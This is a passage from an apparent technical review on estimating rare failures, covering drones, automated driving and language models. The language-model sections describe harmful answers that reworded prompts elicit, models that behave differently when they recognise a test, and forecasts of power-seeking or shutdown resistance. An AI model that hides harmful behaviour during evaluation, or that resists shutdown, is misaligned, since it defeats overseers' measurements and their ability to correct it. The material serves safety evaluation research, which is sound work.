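|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | No | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 |
| 5.1 | Yes | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5.5 | Yes | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6.0 | Yes | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Over many flights, these contributions average 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the correct value. About 570 flights give an error of 10%, so the test takes less than ten minutes instead of 11 years.

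The ideal Q would contain only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. O'Kelly and colleagues note that this would make the estimate exact, but that nobody can construct this Q without already knowing p. They used the cross-entropy method, which moves closer to the ideal Q in rounds. For the drone, a tester could simulate ordinary flights, take the 1% with the strongest gusts from the left, and centre the next round on their average, which is about 2.7. Repeating this once, with the proper weights, moves the centre to about 5.2.

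A driving simulation is harder because it involves hundreds of random choices, and a run's weight is the product of one ratio per choice. If a tester doubles the probability of each of 100 choices, that run's weight is about 10⁻³⁰. When weights vary this much, a few runs can determine most of the average.

### The failure region on the other side

Suppose the drone also crashes if the gust is below −5. By symmetry, the true probability of a crash doubles to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who doesn't know about this weakness uses the same curve centred on 5. The chance that a draw from it falls below −5 is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so the test will almost certainly not include one. The estimate is still 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, and the calculated error is still 10%. Running a million flights would shrink the calculated error to about 0.2% without correcting the estimate.

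Textbooks describe importance sampling as unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average. This holds if Q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under P. The curve centred on 5 meets this condition because a bell curve never quite reaches zero. About one draw in 10²³ would be a gust below −5, with a weight of at least 2 × 10¹⁶. Those draws would correct the average, but no one could run enough flights to see one.

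*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version of this result, in which the two failure regions can be at different distances from the centre. If the drone could withstand gusts from the right only up to 4, those gusts would cause about 110 times as many crashes as gusts from the left. A test centred on 5 would still miss all the crashes from the right, and the estimate would be less than 1% of the true value. The paper also shows that the error calculated from the data will usually look acceptable.

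Someone who knows about both regions can easily fix this by taking half of the draws from a curve centred on −5. The same 570 flights then give the right total, with an error of 10%.

Common search methods do not always find every important failure region. Arief and colleagues tested several on a two-dimensional problem with two such regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them and underestimated the probability of failure by about half, even though its calculated error was below 5% in most settings. The method performed well with two bell curves, but a tester has to suspect that there are two regions before choosing two curves.

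### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of more frequent events, each contained in the one before. The failure probability is the product

p = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | Fₘ),

where each factor is the chance of reaching the next level from the current one. Six steps with a probability of 0.1 give 10⁻⁶. For the drone with its original weakness, six such steps lead to a gust of 4.75, and the chance that a gust above 4.75 is also above 5 is 0.287.

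| Level | Gust above | Chance of reaching it from the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.1 |
| Crash | 5 | 0.287 |

The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random gusts and keeps the strongest 100. The weakest of those sets the first threshold. As *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains, the 100 gusts become starting points for Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces new samples through small random changes. The tester rejects any change that takes a gust below the threshold and accepts the others often enough to match the profile. This produces a new set of 1,000 gusts above the threshold, and the tester again keeps the strongest 100.

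*SCARCE* (2026) notes that with a fixed number of samples at each level, the total grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The number of samples needed for random testing grows with 1/p. For the drone, an estimate with a 10% error would take about 40,000 simulated gusts if the samples at each level were independent. The real number is higher, because successive gusts in a chain resemble each other. The total is far more than 570, but the tester doesn't have to work out in advance where the failures are.

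The tester still needs a score for how close each run came to failure, and with a poor score the tester can again miss a region of failures. If the score is the strength of the gust from either side, the tester keeps runs from both regions in every round. If the score measures only the strength of gusts from the left, the tester discards every gust from the right in the first round, and the estimate is again half the true value.

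Even with a sensible score, the chains may not move between separate failure regions or explore all of them properly. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional problem, multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to handle several failure regions at once. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system tests that drew on practitioners' views, found that companies already use similar techniques. The practitioners saw the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

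### Extrapolating from near failures

Sometimes there is a record of near failures but no simulator in which to create worse ones. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way to extrapolate. It shows that for many distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance of exceeding the threshold by more than y is

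(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. The analyst fits the two numbers to the near failures and reads off the probability at the point of failure.

Suppose the drone's operator has logged 10,000 flights without a crash. The strongest 1% of gusts from the left, about 100 of them, exceed 2.33 by an average of 0.34. With 100 observations, ξ is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The table shows how much that uncertainty matters when the curve has to extend from 2.33 to 5.

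| Shape ξ | Estimated crash probability | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 times too high |
| 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times too high |
| −0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 times too low |
| −0.2 | 0 | The fitted curve ends at 4.4 |

Extrapolation over a shorter distance is much more reliable, so the method works best when the record includes some very close calls.

Traffic researchers usually measure closeness by time-to-collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the curve to short times in simulated traffic and treats a time of zero as a crash, so it needs no crash records. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of such measures, describes how Anis and colleagues recently used data from automated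 vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk in real time on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

The method assumes that failures are more extreme versions of the near failures in the record. This is plausible for late braking, since for each driver who crashes, many others stop just in time, but it is much less plausible for software. CrowdStrike's earlier updates produced no near misses from which anyone could have predicted the crash, because none of them had made the software read the missing value.

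### Finding failures without measuring them

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures with an algorithm that controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors or the behaviour of other drivers. The algorithm learns which sequences of disturbances lead to a failure, giving priority to the more likely ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a commercial automated trucking system with this method and with another that generates failures using a diffusion model. Both methods found failures where random testing had found none.

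These searches do not by themselves give the probability of a failure. On the drone, a search would soon find gusts just above 5, the most likely gusts from that side to cause a crash. The tester would know that a crash is possible and how likely a gust of about that strength is, but not the total probability of all the gusts that cause crashes. If 60 out of 100 searches ended in a crash, the 60% would measure how good the algorithm is at searching. O'Kelly and colleagues make the same objection to simulation methods that only look for any crash.

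The number of failures found can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive.

Searching can still help with estimating. A tester who runs several searches from different starting points may discover the gusts from the right, and can then centre some of the draws on them. But even if the searches find nothing new, other kinds of failure may remain.

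### What the driving studies measured

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated about two kilometres of a Californian highway with six vehicles, one of them under test. They modelled the other drivers on videos of real traffic and estimated how often the time-to-collision would fall below various thresholds. The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing. This gain is modest compared with the drone's, partly because the simulation had about 500 random variables and the researchers had to restrict the search to keep the weights stable.

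To check the results, they ran 1.3 million random simulations with one of the driving programs. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, these gave a probability of 1.33 in 1,000 (standard error 0.03), while the 100,000 importance samples gave 1.08 in 1,000 (standard error 0.10). The gap is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance could explain it, since it was the largest gap among four thresholds, but a sampler that partly missed a dangerous region would also be expected to give a lower estimate.

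*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains from training a neural network to control the surrounding traffic. The other vehicles drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments the network makes a selected vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Because nearly all of the driving stays natural, nearly all of the ratios that make up each weight equal 1, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

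The table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate, p, to within 30% at 90% confidence. Random testing needs about 30/p tests to do this.

| Setting | Random tests | Tests with trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
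| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real car reacted to virtual traffic fed into its software. Nobody could have driven 25 million tests there to check the results, but the researchers did check the method for the 400-metre highway by running 234 million ordinary simulations. These gave a crash rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, which agreed with the weighted results. This comparison is the best evidence for the method, but it rests on only about 37 crashes. That count is uncertain by about 16%, so if the method had missed a region that caused one crash in ten, the comparison might not have revealed it.

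Feng and colleagues also tried a version in which the network learned from the traffic it was controlling. This version produced too low an estimate of the car's normal crash rate, even though the crash rate in that traffic had risen sharply during training, which looked like success.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of test part of a proposed assessment by independent examiners. *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for an average human driver. A system that crashes about once every 330 miles doesn't really need a rare-event method, because about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation would measure its crash rate to within 10%. The method will matter more for cars that are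 nearly as safe as human drivers.

The test identifies critical moments by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash in the same situation. This is a sensible guide to dangerous traffic, but an automated car may fail where a person would not. In those situations the other vehicles keep behaving normally, so the test finds such failures only as often as random testing would. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

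The other part of their assessment checks 14 basic skills, such as avoiding a vehicle that cuts in, and Autoware.Universe passed six. To certify a skill from a limited number of tests, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. In the cut-in example, they assume that a pass rules out failure in nearby cases, and they don't test cases they classify as trivial. The alarm app shows why these are strong assumptions for software.

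### When the profile or the simulator is wrong

The calculated error of 10% covers only random variation in the sampling. If the standard deviation of the drone's real gusts is 10% larger than the tester assumed, the true crash probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly ten times the estimate. If the gusts are as assumed but the real drone crashes at 4.5 instead of the simulator's 5, the true probability is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 12 times the estimate. Small errors matter this much because the probability falls steeply at the far end of the curve, where there are hardly any data to reveal a mistake.

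Mistakes in the profile are easier to correct than mistakes in the simulator, which require running the flights again. The results of the 570 flights remain valid for the gusts that were simulated, so the tester only has to recalculate the weights with the corrected profile, and the error stays at about 10%. The same is true if the profile changes later, as long as the important gusts were among those simulated.

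*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) shows how an optimistic model can hide failures. In one example, a car follows another at a distance its designers believe is always enough to brake safely. The calculation assumes hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. When the simulated car braked at only 3 metres per second squared, a typical value for highway driving, about 0.85% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision.

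Driving simulators have to imitate people, which is harder than imitating gusts. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic data that simulated drivers trained on it may not crash at a realistic rate. Liu and colleagues therefore make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. They adjust how often each type of mistake happens until the mix of crashes resembles real statistics. Matching those statistics is a useful check, but different combinations of mistakes could produce the same mix of crashes and still test an automated car very differently. O'Kelly and colleagues also note that recordings of ordinary traffic don't show how people behave around automated cars.

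Some hazards are missing from the simulator. Feng and colleagues refer to a scheme that divides driving conditions into six layers, including weather and temporary changes to the road, but their tests cover only two, the shape of the road and the movement of other vehicles. Such a test could not have shown that Waymo's cars would drive into deep water or past a row of cones, however many crashes it produced.

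### Aiming for an upper bound

If a search for failures may be incomplete, a tester might prefer an estimate that can only be too high. Arief and colleagues provide one for systems with what they call orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if the system fails in some conditions, it also fails whenever every condition is at least as extreme. Therefore, if the system survives some conditions, it also survives all milder ones.

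Their method has two stages. In the first, the tester runs a few thousand simulations, many of them near the point of failure, and marks as safe only what the successful runs prove safe. Everything else counts as a failure, even if nobody has seen the system fail there. A neural network then draws a simpler boundary that may enlarge this failure region but never shrinks it. In the second stage, the tester uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of the enlarged region. Because the region's shape is known, an algorithm can find every place where the samples need to be centred. A poor first stage loosens the upper bound on the probability of failure but doesn't invalidate it.

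On the two-dimensional problem, this bound stayed above the true value, even though its first stage used samples from the cross-entropy search that had found only one region. Arief and colleagues also tested a simulated car following another for a minute while the leading driver randomly changed acceleration 15 times. Random testing produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. They estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take about 400 seconds with their method and 3.7 months with random testing.

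The assumption holds for the load on a bridge, and probably for many physical disturbances, such as a gust or a sudden stop by the car in front. It often fails for software, and Arief and colleagues accept that their guarantee doesn't apply to systems that don't satisfy it.

Dietrich and colleagues give a bound that needs no such assumption. They take a share α of the draws from wherever their search has found failures and the rest from the real profile, which limits every weight to 1/(1 − α). This limit lets them calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for any number of draws, and the bound holds at the stated confidence even if the search missed some failures. In a test on a simulated quadrotor drone, the search missed some failures. After a million simulations, the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing and a true rate of about 1.37%.

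At a failure rate near 1%, this is a small gain, and for very rare failures the bound costs more than random testing. With N draws, it can never be lower than about

7 · ln(2/β) / (3N · (1 − α)),

where 1 − β is the confidence level. At 95% confidence and with half of the draws from the real profile, this is about 17/N. A bound of one in a million would then take at least 17 million simulated flights, whereas the rule of three requires 3 million clean ones. Some cost of this kind is unavoidable. If the tester assumes nothing about where the remaining failures are, only the draws from the real profile can be relied on to reach them, and those draws reach them no faster than ordinary use would.

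## How well can rare harmful behaviour in language models be estimated?

A language model that has refused a harmful request 9,999 times may comply the next time, because its answers are partly random. It writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

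### Unusual outputs and unusual prompts

A harmful answer can be rare because an ordinary prompt occasionally gets an unusual output, or because few people send the prompt that reliably produces it. In the formula for the pfd, F(x) was either 0 or 1. For a language model, it becomes r(x), the probability that prompt x gets a harmful answer:

chance of harm per query = Σ P(x) · r(x).

Suppose two models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a random query. Model A has that chance on every prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million and never to any other. If a tester sends 1,000 random prompts 1,000 times each, the chance of seeing a harmful answer is 63% with model A but only 0.1% with model B. An attacker would need a million attempts on average against model A, but only one against model B after finding the right prompt.

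*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often a given kind of output appears. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimate how often a random prompt triggers a behaviour, mostly with greedy decoding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers both rare outputs and rare triggering prompts by measuring r(x) on a small set of prompts and forecasting how high it will go in a larger set.

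| Study | What is rare | Behaviour | Range | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Output | Harmful, flattering or invented answers | Around 10⁻⁴ and above | 10,000 direct samples per prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Output | Chosen words, or a high profanity score | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Separate reference estimates |
| Jones and colleagues | Both | Mainly chosen sentences and keywords | From 100–1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000 | Larger sets of generated prompts |
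| Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | One chosen next token | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Over-long or repetitive answers | About 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 | Direct sampling in four cases |

### One prompt, 10,000 answers

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from a published benchmark to five open models and collected 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when each was sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, which had the lowest figures of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A small test could also have ranked the models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when each request got only a few answers, but less safe after 1,000.

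Collecting that many answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also used importance sampling. They drew 1,000 answers per request from a modified version of each model that gave harmful answers more often. Most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. The paper reports a 10- to 20-fold saving and says 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. In a test with only 20 harmless prompts for each behaviour, the method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at estimating how often two models flattered the user or invented facts.

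At 10⁻⁴, however, direct sampling is a weak check on the importance-sampling estimates. At that probability, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and a count of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any probability from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is also biased because it leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in 10,000 tries. If it does, the direct estimate is at least ten times too high, and a correct importance-sampling estimate will look too low. Smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, have no useful check.

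The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't use it.

### Checking estimates near one in a billion

Yang and colleagues chose events whose probability they could find in another way. In the simplest case, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the next 10 to 50 tokens after a fixed prompt. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, so the researchers could generate ordinary outputs and add up the target token's probability at each step until the token appeared or the output ended. The average of these sums over many outputs estimates the chance that the token appears. If the token's probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, an output that never contains it still has a sum of 10⁻⁸. Even for the rarest events, the standard error of these reference values was about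 1%.

They then tested importance sampling on 319 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, again drawing outputs from modified versions of each. For 60 single-token events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, they made repeated estimates, each from 128 outputs. The 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude across the events, or a factor of about 15. If an event's true probability were 10⁻⁸, an error of that size would put the estimate at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This range is wide, but 128 direct samples would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

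For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Preparing the modified model takes far more computation than drawing those 1,100 outputs, but even with that included, direct sampling needed about 950 times as much computation as the method.

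The method's advantage over direct sampling was much smaller for more complicated events. It was at most 35 times as efficient when three chosen tokens had to appear in a fixed order, and at most 11 times as efficient when they could appear in any order. For a common event, with a probability of about one in 390, direct sampling was 59 times as efficient as the method. A harmful answer can take many more forms than three tokens in any order, so the smaller gains on complicated events are probably a better guide to the method's efficiency on real harms.

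Yang and colleagues accept that their events are stand-ins, and argue that finding realistic, rare and verifiable events is a research problem in itself. The independent check matters because the modified model may miss some of the ways the event can happen, as the drone test missed gusts from the right. When the event is a chosen token, comparing the estimate with the reference value would reveal this mistake, but nobody has such a value for a rare harmful answer.

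### From a small test to many queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call r(x) the elicitation probability of a prompt. They define three measures of risk over n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest r(x) among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts for which r(x) is above a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n prompts produces the behaviour when each gets one answer, or 1 − (1 − r(x₁)) · … · (1 − r(xₙ)).

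The measures can rank two sets of prompts differently.

| Measure | 999 prompts at 10⁻⁵ and one at 0.2 | 1,000 prompts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 21% | 63% |

The forecast applies extreme value theory to the ten prompts with the highest r(x) in the test. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest r(x) falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest value is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. Small errors in the test can noticeably change the forecast. If the value for 1,000 prompts had been 10^−4.8, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.019 instead of 0.1.

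For the main experiment, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which Anthropic has since replaced. For worst-query risk, they used one specific harmful sentence as the behaviour, because its probability can be calculated without generating any answers.

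The forecasts of worst-query risk were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. The paper states that 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, with 86% within a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the test prompts.

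The other two measures were easier to forecast. Forecasts of behaviour frequency, which the researchers tested with keywords, were wrong by a factor of six or seven on average. Forecasts of aggregate risk were wrong by a factor of 20 when the test had 1,000 prompts. In a smaller experiment with answers generated by Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest r(x) would exceed one half.

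These errors are large, but without this method, a developer who has seen no harmful answer in 1,000 prompts would have only the rule of three, which gives the same bound whether or not the model came close to failing. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it over about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six.

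### Random prompts

Current work on this problem began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton asked how often a random input makes a model choose one particular next token under greedy decoding. Their benchmark has eight ways of generating random inputs and three tiny models, with one, two and four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu reuse this benchmark.

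Parulekar and Liu tested four methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two apply importance sampling to the inputs. For the rarest tokens, these two often found no input that produced the token, so they returned an estimate of zero. A third method, from Wu and Hilton, works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally from its input. It recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent, and its estimates are usually too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. Its estimates are closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and it may count activations that no real text would produce.

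Which method is best depends on how the errors are scored. Some common scores become infinite when an estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with the help of the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead give an estimate p of a true probability q the penalty

∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2 instead, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times that for the high one.

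With α at 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method was best on two of the models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the third. With α at 2, Wu and Hilton's method was better because its overestimates incurred little penalty. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer it for this reason. The results are least certain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the "true" value has a standard error of 48%.

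Eshra and colleagues study whole answers from much larger models. Their method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them by a fixed rule into a string of 40 tokens from a second model's vocabulary. The resulting distribution of prompts is explicit, so other researchers can sample from it again. RARETRAP then uses subset simulation to estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely repetitive answer or one of at least 20,000 tokens. Such answers waste computing time, but they aren't harmful in the way weapon instructions are.

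Given prompts from the same distribution, the ten open models' probability of producing an over-long answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the distribution could matter as much as changing the model. For another Nemotron model, the probability fell from 55% to 0.9% when the prompts came from a different vocabulary.

The lowest estimate for a commercial model was a 2.3 in 10,000 chance that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and direct sampling with that many would have found about one such answer. The commercial models' output was random, so their estimates don't separate the effect of unusual prompts from that of unusual answers.

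The researchers compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five RARETRAP runs was within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only within the range those comparisons covered, and they state that the probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### Prompts outside the distribution

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be badly wrong for the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 alternatives. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 26 versions, the average probability would be at least 1.1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original.

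Angell and colleagues therefore estimate risk over a whole set of prompts. If a share s of the test prompts has an r(x) of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has an r(x) above τ is 1 − sⁿ. They put 30% of their 7,725 rewordings in a test set and used it to predict the results on the other 70%. The predictions agreed well with the actual results. But the split was random, so almost every request in the second set also had a rewording in the first. The result is much weaker evidence for predictions about requests on new subjects than for predictions about new wordings of familiar requests.

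The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, like the zero-failure bound, rely on the assumption that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Both can therefore underestimate the risk if even a small share of later queries are of a new kind, because those queries can produce most of the harm.

They answer that past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, and that developers can collect suitable prompts from earlier use or a small public trial. They concede that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They also propose updating the forecast while the model is in use. This would help if the risk rose gradually, but an attacker's new prompt might succeed before the forecast changed.

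### When the grader makes mistakes

Somebody has to decide which answers are harmful, and with thousands of answers, that is usually another model. Suppose this grader catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. If the true probability of harm is p, the grader will flag a share

s · p + f · (1 − p)

of all answers. With p at one in 10,000, s at 90% and f at one in 1,000, the result is about 11 in 10,000, which is 11 times too high. Only one flagged answer in 12 is really harmful. To keep false alarms below a tenth of the true rate, f would have to be under one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300,000 harmless answers without a false alarm.

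Importance sampling can hide this problem. If the modified model refuses only 1% of the time, 500 of its answers include about five refusals, each with a weight of about 100. The grader will probably judge all five correctly, in which case the estimate includes no false alarms on refusals. In about one of every 200 such tests, the grader will misjudge one refusal, which adds 100/500 to the estimate and raises it to about 20%.

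Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable model could produce harm that escapes detection. Their comparison with direct sampling could not reveal harm that the grader always misses, because both methods used the same grader. The estimated probability also depends on the cut-off for harm. Their grader gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful.

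Jones and colleagues check for a particular sentence or keyword instead of using a grader. They point out that checking for one sentence misses the same instructions in a different order. A keyword check would also wrongly count a refusal that mentions the word. Yang and colleagues can verify their estimates so precisely because their events require no judgement about harm.

### When a model recognises a test

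A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts and never answers those harmfully, but gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 of all other prompts. The test will measure a rate of one in 100,000, a hundred times too low. More samples will only make the wrong figure more precise. A model can also mistake real use for a test, as one of Anthropic's apparently did during the breaches reported in July.

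A model's ability to recognise tests does not make an estimate less accurate for a prompt that arrives in real use exactly as it did in the test. With the same parameters and settings, the model's output probabilities depend only on the text it receives, including any hidden instructions and the earlier conversation. Test recognition can therefore mislead only when the text in real use differs from the text in the test, which makes it another case of prompts outside the tested distribution. It is an especially troublesome case because the features that mark a prompt as a test may also make a harmful answer less likely.

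This is a particular concern for artificial tests. Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to forecast whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, and they caution that its answers might not reflect its behaviour on more open-ended prompts. Prompts from real use should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, described by Eshra and colleagues, measures behaviour in conversations like those in real use, but it relies on direct sampling and loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

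Developers could combine the two approaches by taking prompts from real use and applying importance sampling to the answers. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure r(x) with less computation, and Angell and colleagues propose estimating frequencies for a realistic distribution of prompts. Combining them would make it easier to measure how often common prompts produce unusual answers. But a sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly miss a harmful answer that depends on a one-in-a-million prompt, however many answers the developers drew for each prompt.

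## How does a verified fallback limit harm when the main system meets an unknown input?

Testing and importance sampling help estimate how often a system fails, but neither gives much information about an input that nobody has tried or modelled. Engineers can limit the harm from such an input without predicting it if a simpler controller can take over in time. For example, a car's driving software may misjudge a strange object on the road, but the car will not hit the object if a basic braking program takes over while there is still room to stop.

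### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues introduced. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, describe its parts:

- The main controller does the job well but is too complex, or changes too often, for anyone to prove it safe.
- The fallback controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe if it takes over in time.
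- The decision module checks the system at regular intervals and hands control to the fallback when necessary.

The fallback takes over "in time" if the system is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback could keep it safe from then on. The recoverable region is the set of all such states. The definition has no time limit because nobody knows in advance how long the fallback will need to overcome the system's momentum. Being recoverable is also a stricter condition than being safe now. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from a wall, has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash.

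The decision module can act only when it makes a check, so it has to look one decision period ahead. The main controller may keep control only if every state the system could reach within that period is still recoverable. If x is the current state, Δt the decision period and R the recoverable region, the condition is

Reach(x, Δt) ⊆ R.

Yang, Islam and colleagues use a slightly looser version, in which states during the period need only be safe, but those at the end must be recoverable.

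A short proof shows that this works if the system starts in a recoverable state. If a check succeeds, the system will still be recoverable at the next check. If a check fails, the fallback takes over at once, while the state is still recoverable, and keeps the system safe.

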